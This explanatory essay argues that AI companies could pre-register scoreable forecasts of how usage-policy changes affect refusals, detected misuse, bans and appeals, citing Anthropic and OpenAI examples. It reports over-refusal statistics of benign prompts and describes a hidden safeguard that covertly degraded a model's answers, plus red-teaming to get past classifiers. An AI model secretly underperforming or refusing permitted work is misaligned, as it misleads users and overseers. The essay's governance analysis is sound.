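# Pre-registered forecasts for changes to AI companies' usage policies

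## Usage policies, how they change, and what a forecast would add

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is a company's published rules on what people may do with its AI products. The rules range from obvious bans, such as those on malware and child sexual abuse material, to contested questions, such as whether a political campaign may use a chatbot to write to individual voters. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the developers explicitly prohibited disinformation, but only nine explicitly prohibited political content.

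AI companies often revise their usage policies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both did so in the autumn of 2026, and both gave reasons. Such announcements usually don't estimate how many more requests the model will decline, how much misuse the company will catch, or how many customers will leave. A company could publish a forecast of these numbers before the change takes effect and let others score it once the results are in. Whether that would be worth the trouble depends largely on what a usage policy does, which isn't obvious.

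A usage policy binds users, while guidelines for model behaviour set how the model should answer, what it should decline and what tone it should take. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite, yet do not block users from generating impolite text. Either can also change without the other. When OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in October 2025, viral posts mistook the new wording on licensed advice for a ban on health and legal answers. OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. If they were right, OpenAI changed its policy without changing the refusal rate (the share of a defined set of requests that a model declines).

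A safety framework for catastrophic risk differs from a usage policy because it binds the company rather than its users. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one such framework and sets safeguards in proportion to the risk. A model's capabilities trigger these safeguards. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A usage policy applies to what users do, and most of the harms it covers are smaller and far more frequent, such as scams, fake reviews and harassment. A company can check predictions about such common events within months, which is one reason to try forecasting here.

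### From the written rule to the user's account

A usage policy becomes binding through the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract with the user and include the usage policy, so breaking the policy breaches the contract.

Most users never read the usage policy. They encounter its rules through the model and the software around it. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its flagship model at the time. According to the report, OpenAI removed some erotic content from the training data because it violated the usage policy, then fine-tuned the model to refuse some requests, such as direct requests for illicit advice. Companies also run classifiers alongside the finished model. These programs label a request or an output as allowed or not, and can stop it in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a process that goes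 from writing the policy through training and testing to real-time enforcement, as well as a search for new kinds of misuse.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or terminate their access. Banned users can appeal, as Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) explains. A block by a real-time safeguard does not by itself mean the user violated the policy, so a forecast has to specify whether it counts refusals or violations.

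A forecast also has to specify which users it covers. Anthropic may write different restrictions into its contracts with some government customers, and people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow similar exceptions for approved partners, case by case.

These layers don't have to change on the same day. A company can retrain a classifier without editing its policy, or edit the policy without retraining anything. The effective date is when the policy takes legal effect, but the system's behaviour may have changed weeks earlier or may never change.

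### Two rewrites in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic announced its new usage policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. It describes most of the edits as clarifications. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives customer feedback and the evolving capabilities of the company's models as the general reasons for the changes. Claude had taken on longer and more independent work since the last version, and over the year the company had seen new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

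The largest addition is a section on deceptive campaigns. It prohibits fake accounts, hidden sponsorship of political messages and networks of websites falsely presented as independent of each other. Anthropic had caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude for this kind of work. Anthropic says the old policy already prohibited it, in rules spread across four sections. However, Rijo (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, and counted the ban on manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers as new.

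Rijo also found that the new policy drops the September 2025 policy's blanket ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The enforcement clause changed too. Anthropic could previously act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, and can now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. This appears to lower the threshold for enforcement, but it may only describe what Anthropic's staff were already doing. For example, the new clause adds warnings to the list of measures, and Anthropic had already named warnings among its measures in July.

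Journalists did not even agree on which way the election rules had moved. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, an article for the technology site Engadget, had Anthropic tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Rijo gave prominence to the end of the targeting ban. Both had a point, because the rules on deception grew wider and the rule on targeting disappeared. (The new text took effect nine days after the midterm elections of 3 November, so it can have done little for them in either direction.)

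OpenAI posted its revision on 21 October, with effect from 20 November. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer restrictions on using its models and outputs to train rival models, clearer protections for children and teenagers, and clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. It also lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement work and for platforms that resell access to its models. OpenAI says it updates the rules both to avoid being too restrictive and to strengthen protections, a general reason that would fit almost any change in either direction. It gives a more specific reason for the training rule, arguing that training another model on OpenAI's outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that should go with them.

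That is a causal claim that could be quantified, but neither OpenAI's policy nor its summary has a figure for what any of the changes should achieve. The explanation at the top of Anthropic's announcement has none either. OpenAI's changelog, which goes back to February 2021, also describes fourteen rounds of edits without such figures. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began monitoring for violations instead. The changelog contains no estimate of how this would affect misuse.

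Anthropic came a little closer to a forecast six days after its announcement. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), it analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic expected the share to "increase" as Election Day approached. It gave a baseline and a direction but no size, so even the smallest rise would confirm the prediction. The prediction was also about news-driven demand, not the effect of a rule.

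In the same analysis, about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that violated the election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is five conversations. A second sample with the same underlying rate could easily contain two or nine by chance. Nobody could detect the effect of a policy change in numbers that small, and a company that wanted to forecast this outcome would have to examine millions of conversations first.

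### The proposal in one example

The change from "learn" to "suspect" offers a more workable outcome. Suppose that Anthropic had published this on 11 November 2026, the day before the new policy took effect (the forecast is invented):

> Anthropic will overturn the ban in between 9% and 15% of the account-ban appeals it reports for January to June 2027. The probability of this is 80%. The source is the two appeal figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as first published. If they have not appeared by 30 September 2027, the forecast counts as wrong.

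Anthropic reported 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, a rate of about 10.6%. In the summer of 2027, anyone can check the forecast by dividing the published number of overturned bans by the number of appeals. A result of 12% would count as a hit and 19% as a miss. The resolution rule, which is the written rule for deciding the outcome, specifies the data source, the date and what happens if figures are missing. Scientists call this procedure pre-registration because the prediction and the method of checking it go into a dated public record before anyone can know the result.

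Outsiders would learn little from one hit or miss, because a forecaster who states 80% should be wrong one time in five. Over a few dozen such forecasts, they could start to see whether the company's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration. Readers could also compare each forecast with a benchmark that assumes no change, here 10.6%. If Anthropic's forecasts were no more accurate than that benchmark over time, its staff would seem to understand little about the effects of their own rules.

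A forecast of no change would still be useful. Both companies describe much of what they did in 2026 as clarification. A company that believes this should be willing to say on record that the figures will stay about the same, and reluctance to do so would also be informative.

In the example, the share of appeals that succeed could rise or fall. If Anthropic acts on suspicion, it should ban more people by mistake, and more appeals should succeed. But if its staff warn users in doubtful cases where they would once have banned them, fewer doubtful bans reach the appeal stage and the share falls. Somebody at the company would have to think about which effect is stronger, and by how much. A good part of the exercise's value may come from that thinking, before anything is published.

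Companies already publish several things that look like forecasts. When OpenAI tells users who appeal that "we will work to make things right", it makes a promise, which commits it to an action. A target would be "we will bring the share of overturned bans below 8%": it states what the company wants and will work towards. A justification gives the reason for a rule, as OpenAI does for its training restrictions, and as Anthropic does when it calls its policy "calibrated to strike an optimal balance" between beneficial uses and harms. (That is calibration in the everyday sense, with no frequencies behind it.)

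A forecast states what the company expects to happen, whether or not it wants that outcome. Anthropic could predict that the new trigger will lead to more mistaken bans and still defend it as a way to stop influence operations sooner. It should keep the forecast separate from any target for the same figure, because staff who must meet a target have a reason to bias their forecasts.

The main argument for the scheme is that it prevents a company from redefining success later. Suppose the share of overturned bans doubles in 2027. Without a forecast, Anthropic could present this as proof that its appeals process works. If the share halved instead, Anthropic could say that its detection had become more accurate. Either explanation might be true, but if the company had forecast a range of 9% to 15%, it would first have to admit that it had expected a different result. Journalists who disagreed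 about the election rules could also have used a forecast of refusals of campaign requests to see whether Anthropic thought it was becoming stricter or more lenient.

The main doubt is that the same company writes the rule, enforces it and counts the results. In the example, Anthropic's reviewers decide the appeals. They could keep the share under 15% by rejecting more of them, and an outsider looking at the two totals would not notice. Companies can control other figures even more easily. OpenAI disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that it gave no baseline. A forecast of 150 to 300 referrals would have supplied some context, but OpenAI could have met it very easily because it decides when to refer someone.

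A rule change can also affect how much misuse is measured. Anthropic no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, so some conversations that counted as violations in October will not count in December. Detected misuse (the violations the company finds) could then fall even if users behave the same way. A resolution rule can correct for this by counting violations under the old definitions, but it cannot correct for reviewers whose standards change from one half-year to the next, or for a company that misreports its totals. Somebody outside the company needs access to the cases to address those problems.

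## Predictions AI companies have already made about their own rules

The rewrites of autumn 2026 came without figures, but Anthropic has estimated how many customers narrower restrictions would affect. On 28 July 2025 it announced weekly limits on how much Pro and Max subscribers could use Claude, starting in late August. Some customers were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan. Anthropic estimated that the limits would "apply to less than 5% of subscribers based on current usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

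The estimate specifies a restriction, a group of people and a share of that group, as a forecast for a usage policy would, although a usage cap isn't a rule about what people may do with a model.

Anthropic probably got the figure by comparing its records of each subscriber's usage with the new cap and counting those who would have gone over. Usage in July predicts usage in September only if subscribers carry on as before. They might not, because people who know about a cap may ration themselves, and light users may become heavy ones as the tool improves.

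It's also unclear what result would have made the forecast wrong. "Apply to" presumably means that a subscriber reaches the cap, since everyone on the plan is subject to the limits, but the forecast didn't specify a period. Suppose that 2% of subscribers reach the cap each week, and a different 2% every time. After four weeks, 8% have reached it, so Anthropic could call the forecast right based on the weekly figure while a critic called it wrong based on the four-week total. Anthropic also didn't state a probability, and "less than 5%" would be equally correct whether the result was 0.1% or 4.9%.

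A version that others could score might have read: "Between 2% and 5% of people subscribed on 1 September will reach the weekly cap at least once that month (probability 80%)." Anthropic would also have had to promise a date for publishing the result. Even then, the forecast would leave out subscribers who cancelled because they disliked the cap, whether or not they ever reached it.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

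Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. It came with new classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request in the Claude app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic said this affected less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure was a measurement based on "early data", though many readers would have taken it as a guide to what to expect.

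Anthropic handled requests for help in building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would answer them itself, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the model's system card, a 319-page document on its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic said it might weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers, or retraining a small part of the model. This was a new way to enforce the existing ban in the company's terms on using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

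This was a better estimate than the one for weekly limits, because it gave some idea of who would be affected. The two figures together also suggest that the effect on those organisations could be large. If they were of average size, they would account for less than 0.1% of traffic, and the safeguard would degrade the answers to at least 30% of their requests. If they used Claude ten times as much as the average organisation, it would degrade at least 3%. Anthropic didn't publish the figure that matters to such a customer, the share of its own requests that would get a worse answer.

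"Traffic" could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text. The estimate had no time period, range or data source. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked it anyway, since the affected users would not have known they were affected.

Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from open-source developers, former Anthropic employees and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using Anthropic's API would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Anthropic kept the restriction itself and, according to *After backlash,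 Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), defended it partly on national security grounds.

Anthropic (2026) removed both figures, including the 0.03% estimate, from the section on the safeguard when it revised the system card on 11 June. Instead, it wrote that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The card's changelog lists a new description of the safeguard and even a switch to American spelling, but not the removal of the estimates. Removing them was reasonable, since they described a safeguard that no longer existed, but Anthropic could have marked them as withdrawn and published a new estimate.

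A new figure would have been useful because Anthropic expected the numbers to get worse. A hidden safeguard is hard to probe, so the company could limit it to a narrow set of requests. Once users can see when it triggers, they can experiment until they find a way around it, so Anthropic has to make it cover more requests. It warned that this would "unfortunately mean more false positives", according to a copy of its announcement that frb posted as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic predicted the direction of the change but not its size, as it later did for election conversations before the midterms.

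Later figures for Fable 5 concern the other safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in testing. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same percentage for medical and biology questions, along with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic didn't give the starting rate for either reduction, so the figures don't show how often the safeguards still intervene. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 1% to 0.15%.

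Outsiders can at least count visible fallbacks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main benchmark before the launch, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. That doesn't refute Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions". Tasks aren't sessions, and a benchmark probably contains more technical questions than everyday use does. (Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a while, which would complicate any comparison over time.)

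### Reach and trust

The 0.03% figure may well have been accurate. Nathan Lambert, one of the harshest critics, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the safeguard would affect only a small percentage of users. He complained that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, building models.

When a model has a hidden safeguard that sometimes degrades its answers, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell why. The question may have been hard, the model may have made a mistake, or the safeguard may have been triggered. Everyone who works near the restricted topic has this problem, including people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. One developer who replied to Anthropic's announcement pointed out that, while the safeguard was silent, nobody could tell whether evaluation results were comparable either. Many more people therefore had reason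 to doubt their answers than received degraded ones.

A forecast of the share of traffic a restriction will affect doesn't measure its effect on trust. A company that compared the two designs only by that share would have wrongly picked the hidden one. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it chose the hidden version because it could ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic did expect some anger, and its head of product management told Goldman before the backlash that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first, but the bigger complaint turned out to be about secrecy.

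Trust is harder to measure than traffic, but forecasts can address it indirectly. Before the launch, Anthropic could have asked its staff for the probability that it would withdraw or substantially change the safeguard within 30 days. Anyone could have resolved that question from public announcements. The staff might have answered 5%, though it's easy to say in hindsight that the answer should have been high. Even so, to answer they would have had to imagine how AI researchers would react to that passage of the system card. The company could also have forecast how many AI research groups would cut their use of Claude by more than half, which is closer to Lambert's complaint.

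The speed of the reversal is also a problem for forecasting. If a company changes a rule after one day, nobody can measure the rule's effects over six months, and the company could quietly drop its forecast of them, as it dropped the 0.03%. A resolution rule should state in advance what happens in that case. The simplest option is to keep the forecast in the record and mark it as void, with the reason, so that readers can see how many of a company's forecasts end that way.

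### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic more regularly states what it expects and reports back, but about its own safety work. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The policy describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which the company will openly grade its progress.

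Anthropic (2026) hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function". Many of the goals need work from several departments with other priorities, and a published date gives those departments a reason to cooperate. It also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals. The public version has some redactions, but employees and the board see the full version.

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their original wording, including the company's stated confidence for four of them.

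| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Stated confidence | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Achieved by 2 April, with two projects |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Declared achieved on 8 July |
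| Find ways around its own safeguards as well as outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate or high, depending on the part | Retired on 19 October, with one part short of the plan |

On 2 April, Anthropic declared that it had achieved two goals, the data retention report and the security projects. Neither was very demanding. Writing an internal report is almost entirely within a company's control, and outsiders can't read it. Anthropic had also promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one, so it could break the promise only by saying nothing. In May, it announced that it wasn't setting a new goal.

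The goal about getting around safeguards was much better because Anthropic said in advance what it would compare, and readers can see what it counted, though the company still judged its own work. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. In February it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all of those people together, and wrote that a report would compare the two sets of findings. In October it had results for eight questions on each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, or 24 comparisons. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other.

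Anthropic also changed other goals. In May, it moved the deadline for the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", though it had put little effort into the physical security controls that were part of the plan. In July it changed when it must update Claude's public constitution. The 90-day deadline used to run from any relevant internal update, and now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which will usually be later. Anthropic called this a clarification. It documented all of these changes much better than it did the 0.03%, logging them with dates and keeping the old versions, so a critic can reconstruct what happened.

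The main criticism is that none of this binds the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the goals are not commitments, and that Anthropic's commitments aren't really commitments either. He found the Roadmap "mostly very high level", though with some good details, and saw little in it that would force Anthropic to do anything it didn't already want to do.

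He's right that the goals don't bind, but it's less clear that they should. A company that had to meet every goal would set easy ones, and the April pair shows how easy a goal can be even without that pressure. Moving staff to more urgent security work may also have been the right decision. The weakness is that Anthropic decides when a goal has been met and when it can be moved or retired. *Responsible Scaling Policy* prohibits weakening goals merely because the company can't meet them, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of its reasons.

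Forecasts about usage policies have a different weakness. They are harder to get right because much of the outcome depends on other people. Anthropic can finish a report by working harder on it, but it can't decide how many customers will leave after a rule change or how many people will try to run fake news sites with Claude. A good record on these forecasts is therefore evidence of understanding as well as effort.

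A company can sensibly move the date on a goal if its priorities change, but changing a forecast's range after seeing early results makes the forecast worthless. The company can publish a second forecast, but it has to leave the first one in place and accept its score.

Anthropic could turn the Roadmap into a set of forecasts by replacing its statements of "high" or "moderate" confidence with probabilities. If it had given the first phase of the security project a 75% chance of being finished by 15 May, the delay would count as a miss, even if it was a good decision for the company. Five closed goals are too few to show whether Anthropic's confidence is well calibrated. However, the constitution goal fell short on the adversarial testing of its safety arguments, and Anthropic seems to have stated high confidence in that part.

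### Predicting the model's behaviour

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes something closer to real forecasting. Before the model's training ended, OpenAI researchers registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They extrapolated from much smaller models and sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were largely accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders had to trust its account of the timing.

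The GPT-4 system card described a forecast about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI worried that the release would intensify competition between AI developers and lead them to cut corners on safety. It asked expert forecasters how the timing, publicity and commercial arrangements would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce competitive pressure, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI reported these conclusions without probabilities and released the model in March 2023.

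Nobody can score the forecast about waiting, because OpenAI didn't wait. A forecast about a rejected option may help a company decide, but only the forecast for the option it chooses will have a result. For a usage policy, that means writing down what the company expects under the new rule, even if most of the internal discussion was about the alternatives.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes a way to make predictions about models routine. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer runs a set of tests on its model, then has to predict the results of different tests that it hasn't run. In Chan's main example, a regulator designs the new tests and describes them in detail to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and can't run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each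 task. The regulator then compares these predictions with the model's actual behaviour.

If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. If the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer can score 90% by answering "yes" every time, so the 50% Chan mentions as chance for yes-or-no questions can be too low. Elsewhere in the proposal, he suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with independent forecasters who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

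Chan also worries about incentives. Underestimating what a model can do is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more heavily. Developers would then overestimate everything. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. Companies that forecast misuse would face a similar temptation, because a high forecast is safer if the public reacts badly only when misuse exceeds it.

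The idea would be easy to apply to safeguards. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, it measured 85% fewer fallbacks in testing and told users they should see far fewer in practice. Chan has in mind questions like whether fallbacks in real traffic would also fall by about 85%. Anthropic could have forecast a range for that reduction before the update went live, then counted fallbacks for a month afterwards.

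Chan doesn't claim that prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer that is unsure about its model could run more tests instead of predicting the results. Everyone may also predict such results about equally badly, in which case a regulator would learn very little from individual scores. The first objection is weaker for usage policies, because a company can't test in advance how millions of users will respond once a rule is public, even if it can test a classifier as often as it likes before the change.

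## Measuring refusals, misuse and departing users

A company has to decide what to count before it can forecast how people will respond to a new rule. "Refusals", "misuse" and "lost users" each cover several quantities, and if the company picks the wrong one, its forecast can be accurate but uninformative.

### Refusals

Companies use separate sets of harmful and benign prompts to measure refusals, because a single refusal rate could rise by the same amount whether a model declined more requests to build fake news sites or more requests for help with an essay about propaganda. Companies want the first change, but the second makes the model less useful. For the system card of Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic tested both kinds of prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reported the share of responses to harmful prompts that didn't help with the harm, and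 the share of benign prompts, which were sensitive in subject but fine to answer, that the model declined.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, API | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, claude.ai | Refusals of benign prompts, API | Refusals of benign prompts, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
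| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Developers use the API to build a model into their own software, while claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer site. Both use the same model, but on claude.ai it also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. For Fable 5.1, these instructions cut harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised refusals of benign requests from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic can edit a system prompt without retraining the model, so a forecast has to name the product as well as the model.

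A response can include a refusal and still be flagged as harmful. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Someone counting refusals might have scored such an answer as a success.

Anthropic also ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so neither column shows exactly what users encounter. What happens after a classifier flags a prompt also depends on the product. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically only in Anthropic's own apps, while API users got an outright refusal. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. One company could count the switch as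 a refusal, and another could leave it out.

Comparisons over time are harder still because Anthropic routinely updates its tests. It retests older models for each new system card, so figures within one card are comparable, but the same model can score differently from one card to the next. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate of 94.67% on the API is well below the 98.76% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, but this doesn't show that Claude became less safe.

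In September 2026, Anthropic replaced its test of long conversations about influence operations with one that has sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations each, and counts partial help as harmful. A month later, the company announced its new rules on deceptive campaigns. Anyone who had forecast that summer how Claude would score on the old test at the end of the year could not have resolved the forecast. A company can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the test, including the grading instructions and the grading model, and running it alongside the new version.

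A forecast should cover refusals of both malicious and legitimate requests, since a company can often improve one rate at the expense of the other. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

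The trade-off can be avoided. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, on challenging requests that came partly from real use. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), against 59% for Sol. The 91.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 94.67%, because OpenAI's prompts were attacks and Anthropic's were mostly plain requests.

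Overall refusal rates are also too coarse to show the effect of most rule changes. Fable 5.1's benign refusal rate on claude.ai is 0.34%, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. If all 16 policy areas contributed equally to that rate and a new rule doubled benign refusals in one of them, the overall rate would rise to about 0.36%, which is well within the margin of error. A forecast about campaign requests needs a few thousand prompts about campaigns, including many close to the boundary of the new rule.

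#### Test sets and live traffic

A fixed test set shows whether the system has changed, but not how many people the change affects, because nobody knows how closely the prompts resemble what users ask. A company has to estimate that number from live traffic, where harmful requests are usually rare.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests on a sensitive subject are harmful, and a model declines 99.5% of the harmful ones and 0.34% of the rest. It declines about 100 harmful requests and 340 legitimate ones. More than three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes, even though both rates look excellent. If refusals rose by half after a rule change, that figure alone wouldn't show whether the model was declining more harmful requests or more legitimate ones.

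Users also adapt. When they learn that a model won't write targeted campaign messages, they stop asking or disguise the request. The refusal rate in live traffic then gradually falls again, even though the model is as strict as before.

A company can get some of the advantages of both by saving a random sample of real requests from before the change, labelling each one as allowed or prohibited, and running the sample through the old and new systems. Anthropic has done something similar for its classifiers, sampling cybersecurity traffic from two older models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less of this defensive work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

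The way a company draws its sample affects the results. For a related test on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. This is a sensible way to find rare cases, but it will underrepresent whatever the probes tend to miss.

Only the company can run tests on its users' conversations. Outsiders can still write their own prompts and send them through the API before and after a change, which makes refusals the easiest of the three outcomes to check independently. This method would miss changes that apply only to the consumer app, and outsiders would have to publish enough about their prompts for others to judge whether those labeled benign really were benign.

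### Misuse

The number of violations a company detects depends on how many occur and what share it catches. Suppose users commit 10,000 violations in one half-year and the company catches 20% of them, or 2,000. In the next half-year, they commit 8,000 and a better classifier catches 40%, or 3,200. Detected misuse has risen by 60% while actual misuse has fallen by 20%. Reported bans can also rise because the company bans more innocent people by mistake.

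Anthropic's figures for account bans go back to the second half of 2024. The last two columns below follow from the company's totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
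| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's previous usage policy took effect in mid-September 2025, and bans in that half-year were about double those of the half-year before. The policy may not explain the increase, because the July–December total includes about eleven weeks under the policy before it, and Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by month or by rule. It doesn't give the number of active accounts either, so the doubling may partly reflect growth in accounts.

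Anthropic also changed its description of what it was counting. In August 2025, it described enforcement against users who had violated its usage policy. By January 2026, it also mentioned violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and policy on supported regions. If the newer total includes many people who signed up from countries where Claude isn't available, it is a less reliable measure of misuse. Anthropic may have banned such people all along and only later updated the description, but nobody can tell from the totals.

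The best reason for caution is that Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, without rewriting its usage policy in that period. This increase was far larger than any plausible effect of the September rewrite. One possible cause is fake accounts created in bulk. Someone who opens 10,000 accounts with a script adds 10,000 times as many bans as a fraudster with a single account.

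The invented forecast that 9% to 15% of appeals would succeed in the first half of 2027 also looks too narrow, given the past figures. The three figures before the latest one were all between 2.9% and 4.2%, and a forecast based on them in January 2026 would have been much too low. A careful forecaster would now want a much wider range, or would want Anthropic's staff to explain why the share tripled.

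Only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal, so the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded is not the share of all bans that were mistakes. Innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones, but many of them may open another account or switch to a rival instead. The overturned bans make up 0.37% of all bans, which is closer to a minimum for the error rate, assuming Anthropic's reviewers rarely reinstate people who did break the rules.

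#### When detection changes

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material are more informative because the company now separates them by method. Anthropic says it reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the first half of 2025. At that time it described only hash matching, which compares uploaded images with a database of known material. For the second half of 2025, it reported 5,005 pieces and described classifiers as well.

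The figures for the first half of 2026 make it doubtful that the new classifiers caused the eightfold rise. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic submitted, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for previously unknown material. Hash matching alone produced more than twice the previous half-year's total. More users, more image uploads or a larger hash database could each explain this. Because the figures are split by detection method, a forecaster can predict hash matches separately, so that a new classifier doesn't invalidate the forecast.

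Even this series can make a resolution rule ambiguous. Anthropic used to count pieces of content but now counts reports, and one report can cover several pieces. The categories it lists for 2026 also add up to 254 fewer than the total.

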